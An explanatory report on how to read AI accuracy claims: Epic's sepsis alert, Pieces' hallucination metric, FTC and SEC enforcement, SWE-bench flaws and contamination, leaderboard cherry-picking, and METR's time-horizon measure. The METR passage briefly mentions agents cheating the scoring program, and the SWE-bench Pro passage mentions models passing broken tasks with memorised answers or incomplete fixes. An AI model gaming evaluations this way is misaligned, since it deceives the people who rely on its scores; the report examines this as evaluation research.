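In 1,000 hospital stays with a sepsis prevalence of 7%, 70 involve sepsis and the model catches 23 of them. Of the 930 stays without sepsis, 17%, or 158, also trigger an alert. Only 23 of the 181 alerts, about 13%, are correct. The study reported 12%, and the difference comes from rounding the prevalence up from 6.6%. Even if the model caught every case, only 31% of its alerts would be correct at the same specificity.

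Other summary figures could have falsely reassured a hospital. When the model gave no alert, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time, but so were 93% of all patients. Across all patients, the model was right about 80% of the time, whereas a program that never gave an alert would have been right 93% of the time while missing every case of sepsis.

### Epic's reply

Singh traced the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Such a test leaves out the cases clinicians missed, where an alert could help most. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition the wrong one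 for hospitals and patients, but did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

Epic objected mainly to the threshold of 6, which it said would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases, and the AUC is the same at any threshold. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula and accuracy figures.

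Epic's stronger argument concerned 183 sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes a statement in which Epic said the model would probably have identified these patients in real use. On the study's figures, staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one. That may be worth the effort for a disease this deadly, if staff keep responding to alerts that are usually wrong.

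Some studies of patients' treatment support Epic. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that a randomised study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, found that the alert led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Another study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta and colleagues think that result may be seriously biased, because the study relied on billing codes and staff may have begun to record milder cases. The MetroHealth result is more persuasive. It shows that a model with a modest AUC can be useful when the right people receive the alert and act on it, but not that the advertised AUC was correct for Michigan.

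### Reading the doctors' suspicions

A patient's chart also shows what doctors already suspect, because they order blood cultures or antibiotics when they think the patient may have an infection. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient whom doctors were already treating.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports a test of this problem on 77,000 adult patients. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture order. The model was therefore hardly better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. The test cannot show exactly which inputs were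 responsible, but the results fit the researchers' explanation that the model had picked up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

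Wong and colleagues tested the retrained model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and its performance dropped little when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 without showing staff the scores in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham health system. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they left out scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another sign of suspected sepsis. Epic seems to have fixed much of the earlier problem, though perhaps not all of it.

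Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another reason for caution in 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston. Most studies evaluate a model using one score per patient. The Tufts researchers' version of this method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for all other patients. Choosing scores this way requires knowing whether and when sepsis will begin, which no doctor knows at the time. It also discards earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. The researchers compared this method with one that checks, hour by hour, whether recent scores predict sepsis in the next eight hours.

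| Version | Where tested | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own documents | Up to a clinician's intervention | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2021 study | Before a clinician acted | 0.63 |
| 2 | Four health systems | One per patient, before sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | The same four | One per patient, before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |
| 2 | Tufts | One per patient | 0.86 |
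| 2 | Tufts | Hour by hour | 0.62 |
| 2 | Tufts | Hour by hour, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 |

Tufts used the general version of the model without retraining it, so its lower figures may not apply to hospitals that do retrain it. Mass General Brigham's retrained model had an AUC of 0.84 when individual scores were used to predict sepsis within eight hours. But the fall from 0.86 to 0.62 involved the same patients and software, so it came entirely from the method of counting. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, but a simulation at Tufts suggested that early false alarms could then suppress later, correct alerts.

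Version 2 ranked patients better, but most of its alerts were still wrong. At Michigan, it caught 60% of cases with a specificity of 83%, but only 13% of its alerts were correct because 4.1% of patients in the sample had sepsis. At the other three health systems, 20% to 26% of alerts were correct. The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

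The age of a result also matters. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below Epic's figures. Epic replied that the analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. That objection is fair for hospitals using version 2, but Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

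A better description of version 1 at Michigan would have been: "At a threshold of 6, the model flags 18% of stays and catches a third of sepsis cases. About one alert in eight is correct." A hospital could have used those figures, unlike an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, to estimate the extra work and the likely benefit.

### Pieces Technologies and its "hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, advertised a statistic whose meaning was less clear than that of the standard one Epic's customers could examine. Its software uses generative AI to draft summaries of hospital patients' charts, and the company said the software had produced more than 5.4 million of them (Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination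 rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

To interpret such a rate, a hospital has to know what counts as severe, who checked the output and what the 100,000 refers to. A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would give 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries if it is per summary, but 1,080 if it is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors before they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also have to be good enough to notice every such error.

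The Texas attorney general considered the metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have violated the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The two sides settled in September 2024 through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. The settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its advertised metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company must also ensure hospital staff know how far to rely on its products.

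Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the rate was correct. The required disclosures address a more basic problem, that hospitals could not tell what the rate meant, but a well-defined rate can still be wrong.

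### Three federal cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. It can act against an accuracy claim without proving it false if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. Since late 2024 it has used this power against three companies, which respectively sold a detector for AI-written text, facial recognition software and weapons scanners. All three settled.

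| Company | Claim | FTC's allegation | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | About 53% on non-academic text | Evidence for any claim of effectiveness, with a description of it online |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition with top accuracy and zero gender or racial bias | No evidence for either claim | Reliable testing before any claim about bias |
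| Evolv | Scanner detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | False or unsupported claims | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools may cancel contracts |

Workado said its detector worked on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind it could accurately classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. According to the complaint, as quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, developers had trained the model on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. The order requires Workado to keep its evidence for future claims, post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim, and notify eligible customers by email.

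The FTC's documents describe the 53% in two ways. The analysis of the order applies it to AI-generated text only, which would make it a sensitivity, while the press release calls it the accuracy rate on general-purpose content. A detector that recognised 53% of AI-written texts and flagged no human writing would be right about 77% of the time on an even mix of the two. If it also flagged 47% of human writing, its accuracy would be 53%. Both figures are far below 98%, but the difference matters to human writers, who could be wrongly accused in the second case.

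IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias was easier to challenge because no ordinary test could prove it. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that facial recognition tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. The FTC finalized its order in January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) explains that IntelliVision may still claim a lack of bias if it has "competent and reliable testing" to support it.

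Evolv's scanners were in about 800 schools in 40 states, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) lists the claims at issue: that the scanner detected all weapons, ignored harmless personal items and did both better than a metal detector. A single missed weapon would disprove the first claim. The second concerns false alarms, which, as with the sepsis alert, can far outnumber correct ones when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 10,000 carries a weapon, and that a scanner detects 99% of weapons but stops 5% of everyone else. Only about one alarm in 500 would be right, so a school needs to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

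The Evolv settlement also let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 (ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*). The FTC announced the case in November 2024, when even the most recent of these contracts was more than a year old.

### Claims to investors

Securities law applies when a company misleads its investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did most of the work by hand.

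These cases concerned whether the AI did the advertised work at all, which is easier to establish than whether an accuracy figure suits a particular use. Investors can also sue, but in a private securities fraud claim they generally must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about the truth. An executive who sincerely believes the results of a poor test may therefore not be liable to shareholders, but the FTC could still object that the company's advertising lacks evidence.

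### What the law reaches

The consumer cases give companies a reason to keep evidence for any specific claim. Workado's order binds it for 20 years, and Pieces's assurance binds it until 2029 unless Texas rescinds it sooner. California's case against Tesla shows that a misleading product name can also break the law. But a company that calls its software "powerful" or "highly accurate" gives a regulator much less to test than one that advertises 98% accuracy. Strict enforcement against numerical claims could encourage vaguer advertising, which would leave buyers with less information.

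The law is harder to apply when a company reports a true score from an unsuitable test. The FTC could act against Workado because the company had extended its claim to all types of text. If Workado had advertised "98% accuracy on abstracts of scholarly articles" and had evidence for it, the claim would have been much easier to defend, but a marketing agency might still have bought the detector and got the same poor results. Epic's AUC raised a similar difficulty, since even Singh, a critic, accepted the analysis under Epic's own definition of sepsis.

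Hospitals can find such mismatches by testing software on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend, but a small hospital may lack the staff. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work. It also warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible unless developers published their results and test conditions or shared their code and data.

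## SWE-bench Verified: what a benchmark score tells a buyer

Companies that buy AI coding assistants, like hospitals that buy sepsis software, have to judge whether the test behind a developer's published score resembles their own work. From 2024 to early 2026, the best-known coding score came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that they had come to routinely use external benchmark scores when choosing a model.

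### From a bug report to a score

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug files a report, called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The patch usually comes with tests, short programs that check whether the software now behaves correctly.

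The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then edits the code without seeing the tests. A grading program runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the bug is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

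In one sound task, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer, so any working fix passes. But OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a nearly impossible task. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one setting had no effect. The hidden test required the software to display a warning about the setting, in the exact words the programmers chose in a discussion the model could not see.

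OpenAI cared about such faults because it used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Unfair tests made the models look less able than they were, and in a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one of them found a serious flaw. It selected 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect after impossible tasks were removed.

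The 500 tasks cover a small part of a software engineer's work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% to take 15 minutes to an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score was evidence that a model could make small, clearly described repairs to famous Python projects. It was much weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a bank's millions of lines of private Java code.

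### Faulty tests and memorised answers

By early 2026, the best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. On 23 February, it published its answer in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and stopped reporting the score.

At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that the issue did not state. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, loaded a function named "get_annotation". That name was not in the issue, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left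 out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three. The remaining seven faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% in June 2025, after checking 40 tasks that the five leading systems had all failed. The 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and tests that accept bad patches would mostly be among those. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The leading models were close to that limit, so the benchmark could hardly separate the best systems any more.

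OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The issues and their fixes had been on public websites for years. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

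OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI published neither a count of the contaminated tasks nor an estimate of how much the exposure raised scores, so its conclusion that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark goes somewhat beyond the published evidence. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in retiring a benchmark on which Anthropic's models had usually led, although its examples include its own model.

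OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within months it audited the public part of that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done this by guessing unstated requirements, remembering answers or submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. The engineers thought 9.4% of all the tasks had tests that were too weak.

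### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit for use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a full score.

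Even after this adjustment, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the bug.

The study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. But a manager who took a score of 60% to mean that a model closes 60 of every 100 issues without help would have overestimated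 these models by a factor of about two and set aside too little time for review.

### One model, several scores

Much of the difference between published scores comes from the configuration. The table shows results for four older models, each with two scaffolds. OpenAI gave the figures for GPT-4 in 2024, and Brand and Denain collected the others. SWE-bench Lite is an easier subset of the original benchmark.

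| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% |

The scaffold still mattered for later models, though less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the scaffold alone moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A standard scaffold makes comparisons between models fairer, while each developer's own scaffold gives buyers a better idea of what they will get from its product.

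The budget includes the amount of text a model may process, its time limit and the memory of the computer it works on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, testing environment and text limits together. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied only the memory, in which a fivefold increase raised scores on SWE-bench tasks by 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks use more computing power, scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and most generous resource limits. Some models began one task by installing large software packages, which worked on a well-equipped machine but crashed a small one. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the setups match.

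Developers have not always run the whole benchmark either. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems with the rest. If a model solves 80% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it would solve. The true effect of leaving them out is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, and models had already solved 11 of those at least once.

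The number of attempts can make a bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on one attempt. If it makes four independent attempts and gets credit when any of them succeeds, its expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.60)⁴ = 0.974,

or about 97%. The attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands an issue once will often misunderstand it again. If it always solves half of the tasks, solves a fifth of them half of the time and never solves the rest, it still averages 60% on one attempt, but its any-of-four score is only 69%.

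An any-of-four score is useful to a customer who can recognise the right patch. The grading program uses hidden tests to do this, but a new bug has no such tests. Some scaffolds avoid this problem by making several attempts and choosing one to submit before grading, which is legitimate but costs more. Developers may also use different scoring rules for different benchmarks. Meta's *Muse Spark eval methodology* averages 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, but on another benchmark it gives credit for any success in five attempts, as that benchmark's leaderboard does.

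### Sampling error

Even a perfectly documented score has a margin of error, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different result. For a score p on n tasks, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.80 and n = 500, the formula gives 0.035, so the score is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Repeating the same tasks makes the average steadier but doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks. The formula also assumes the tasks are unrelated, but nearly half of them come from Django, so the real uncertainty about Python projects in general is larger.

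Buyers usually want to compare two models, and can do so more precisely if both attempted the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 and model B solves 385, a lead of 3 points. Treated as two separate samples, the scores give a margin of about 5 points on the difference, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But most tasks are easy for both models or too hard for both, and these say nothing about which is better. If A solved 25 tasks that B failed, and B solved 10 that A failed, the margin on the difference is

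1.96 × √(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)²/500) / 500 = 0.023,

or 2.3 points, and A's lead is probably real. This calculation requires the result for each task, which a table of total scores does not contain.

With this information, a vendor could have described an 80% score more accurately: "In one attempt per task, with the scaffold named below, the model passed the tests for 80% (±3.5 points) of 500 small repairs to well-known Python projects. Some of the answers may have been in its training data. In a study of earlier models, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests."

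### The September 2026 launches

Confusion over setups continued after SWE-bench Verified was retired. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models within a few days of each other around the start of September 2026, and each published a result on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer coding tasks.

| Model | Developer | Published DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
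| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Each score is based on only 113 tasks and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the table does not reliably rank the first three models and gives only weak evidence that the fourth is worse. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the four scores also came from setups that the developers only partly disclosed and that sometimes differed materially. Meta, for instance, ran its own model with the mini-swe-agent scaffold at the highest reasoning setting (according to Tenten, a technology site) but took its competitors' scores from a public leaderboard.

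Google said that most of the figures for other companies' models came from those companies. It had done the same in March, when *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model evaluation* (2026) explained that Google used competitors' results at their highest reasoning setting, or the best available if they had published none. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score under the same test conditions. But a developer may try many configurations for its own new model and compare the best result with an older or less carefully tuned result for a competitor.

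Anthropic and Meta reported different scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in their launch tables. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% and Meta 50.3%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic reported 75.4% and Meta 68.3%. The scoring rule alone can produce gaps this large or larger. Meta's *Muse Spark* page lists two OSWorld 2.0 scores for Muse Spark 1.3, 66.9 with partial credit and 32.0 when only fully completed tasks count.

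Some launch figures were less uncertain. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific work, up from 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5. According to a review of the launch by Vellum, an AI software company, each figure had a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. The 28-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

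### Chatbot Arena and the best of many tries

Developers can also improve a published score by choosing which results to publish. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated D points above another should win a share

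1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points to 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the best results. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. A company could use this data to tune its models to visitors' tastes.

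Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. If the standard error is 5 rating points, the developer gains about 10 points by luck.

The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that they had treated developers fairly, because any developer could ask to test unreleased models and they tried to honour every request. They argued that such tests help developers find the version people like best. This is a reasonable defence of testing, since some versions really are better, but the statistical problem remains. The operators could solve it by rating the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice. The public must also be able to use that version. In April 2025 Meta advertised the rating of an experimental Llama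 4 model tuned for conversation, not the one it had released for download. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their rules.

A developer that tries 20 scaffolds on a coding benchmark and publishes the best score benefits from luck in the same way. A customer can ask how many configurations the developer tried and whether it retested the best one on new tasks.

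### Absolute scores and rankings

SWE-bench Verified received far more scrutiny than most benchmarks, so the faults found in it may reflect that scrutiny as much as its quality. A review by Bean and colleagues, in which 29 experts examined 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, suggests that such problems are common. Four of its eight recommendations apply directly to SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark should measure only the ability in question, but some SWE-bench Verified tasks also required a model to guess a function's name. Its tasks should be representative, but nearly half came from one project. Its makers should use statistical methods to compare models and prepare for contamination. OpenAI acknowledged the risk of contamination in 2024, but did not keep any of the 500 tasks secret.

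Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, is more optimistic about using them to rank models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. He concludes that the ranking of models often holds up when their absolute scores do not.

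The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs identify the objects in photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Existing programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old ones nearly always did better again. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt later built a test with quite different categories and noisier labels, and found that it ranked the main types of program in the same order. ImageNet scores were therefore a good basis for choosing a program, but not for predicting its exact accuracy.

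This argument is weaker for coding agents. A fault that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but contamination favors whichever model has seen more of the answers. Hardt and other colleagues found a related problem, that some language models had been trained much more than others on the kind of task a benchmark tests. They proposed giving every model the same additional training before comparing them. A customer cannot do this with a model that is available only through its developer's website.

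Rankings can also change with the definition of success. In METR's study, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 60 of Claude Opus 4's passed the tests, so the two models were about level on the benchmark, but the maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality. Similarly, Fable 5.1 had the lowest of the four DeepSWE scores in September, but Vellum reports that it was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on an independent index that combines many tests. A benchmark also cannot rank models that have all reached the top score. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning on which its predecessor had scored 7.8%. That leaves almost no room for a stronger model to show improvement.

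Rankings are most trustworthy when the same tester runs every model under the same conditions, the gaps between scores are large, and the tasks are too new to be in any model's training data. Even then, a company cannot learn from a ranking whether the best model is good enough for its purpose.

### How practitioners use scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States how benchmarks affected their decisions. The participants worked in research, policy and product development, and included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but outside academic research a high score rarely settled a decision.

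A low score had more influence. It could stop a model from being deployed or make its developers look for a mistake, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer, by contrast, had seen colleagues make small code changes because of a benchmark, but never a launch decision. Another participant became nervous whenever colleagues called a model ready for launch based on a benchmark. In academic research, a better score was often enough by itself. One participant said that a paper would not get published if its method did not beat the benchmark.

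The product and policy workers had good reason to treat scores this way, because they needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, and public benchmarks mostly showed whether it was better than another model. Several therefore built their own tests. The chief technology officer's company couldn't find a benchmark for the kind of data its customers cared about, so it checked its models by hand.

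The sample was small, mostly male and partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these habits are. People may also like to think that marketing figures do not sway them. The interviews took place in September 2024, a month after the release of SWE-bench Verified, and Ganhotra's survey of information officers suggests that benchmark scores have since become a normal part of purchasing. Both findings could be true if companies use scores to draw up a shortlist, then other evidence to make the final choice.

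If buyers use low scores mainly to rule models out, errors that lower a score deserve as much attention as errors that raise it. A company that considered only models scoring above 50% on SWE-bench Verified would have rejected DeepSeek R1-0528 based on Brand and Denain's result of 33%, but kept it based on DeepSeek's own result of 57.6%. An inflated score would probably do less harm at this stage, because a weak model on the shortlist would still have to pass the company's own trial.

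A coding trial can use bugs that the company's engineers have already fixed. The code is private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers, and the engineers who would review the patches in daily work can judge them. If two assistants attempt the same 100 bugs, and the first fixes 14 that the second cannot while the second fixes 4 that the first cannot, the first leads by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. A trial of this size can separate two products that differ clearly, and the company can also use it to measure how much time engineers spend correcting patches. But the tasks will mostly be short, because long projects are expensive to repeat, so the trial is a weaker test of developers' increasingly common claims about how long a task their models can complete.

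## Measuring AI by the length and quality of the work it can do

Claims about task length usually refer to the time horizon, a measure from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026.

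An AI capability measured in hours of work is easier to picture than a benchmark score, but a buyer cannot tell from the hours whether an employer would accept the result. Other researchers therefore ask people to judge finished reports, drawings and videos.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

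METR then gives the model a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β).

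Take a horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so

0.6 × (log₂ 27 − log₂ t) = ln 4 = 1.386.

The task must therefore be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 27 hours, which is about 5.4 hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
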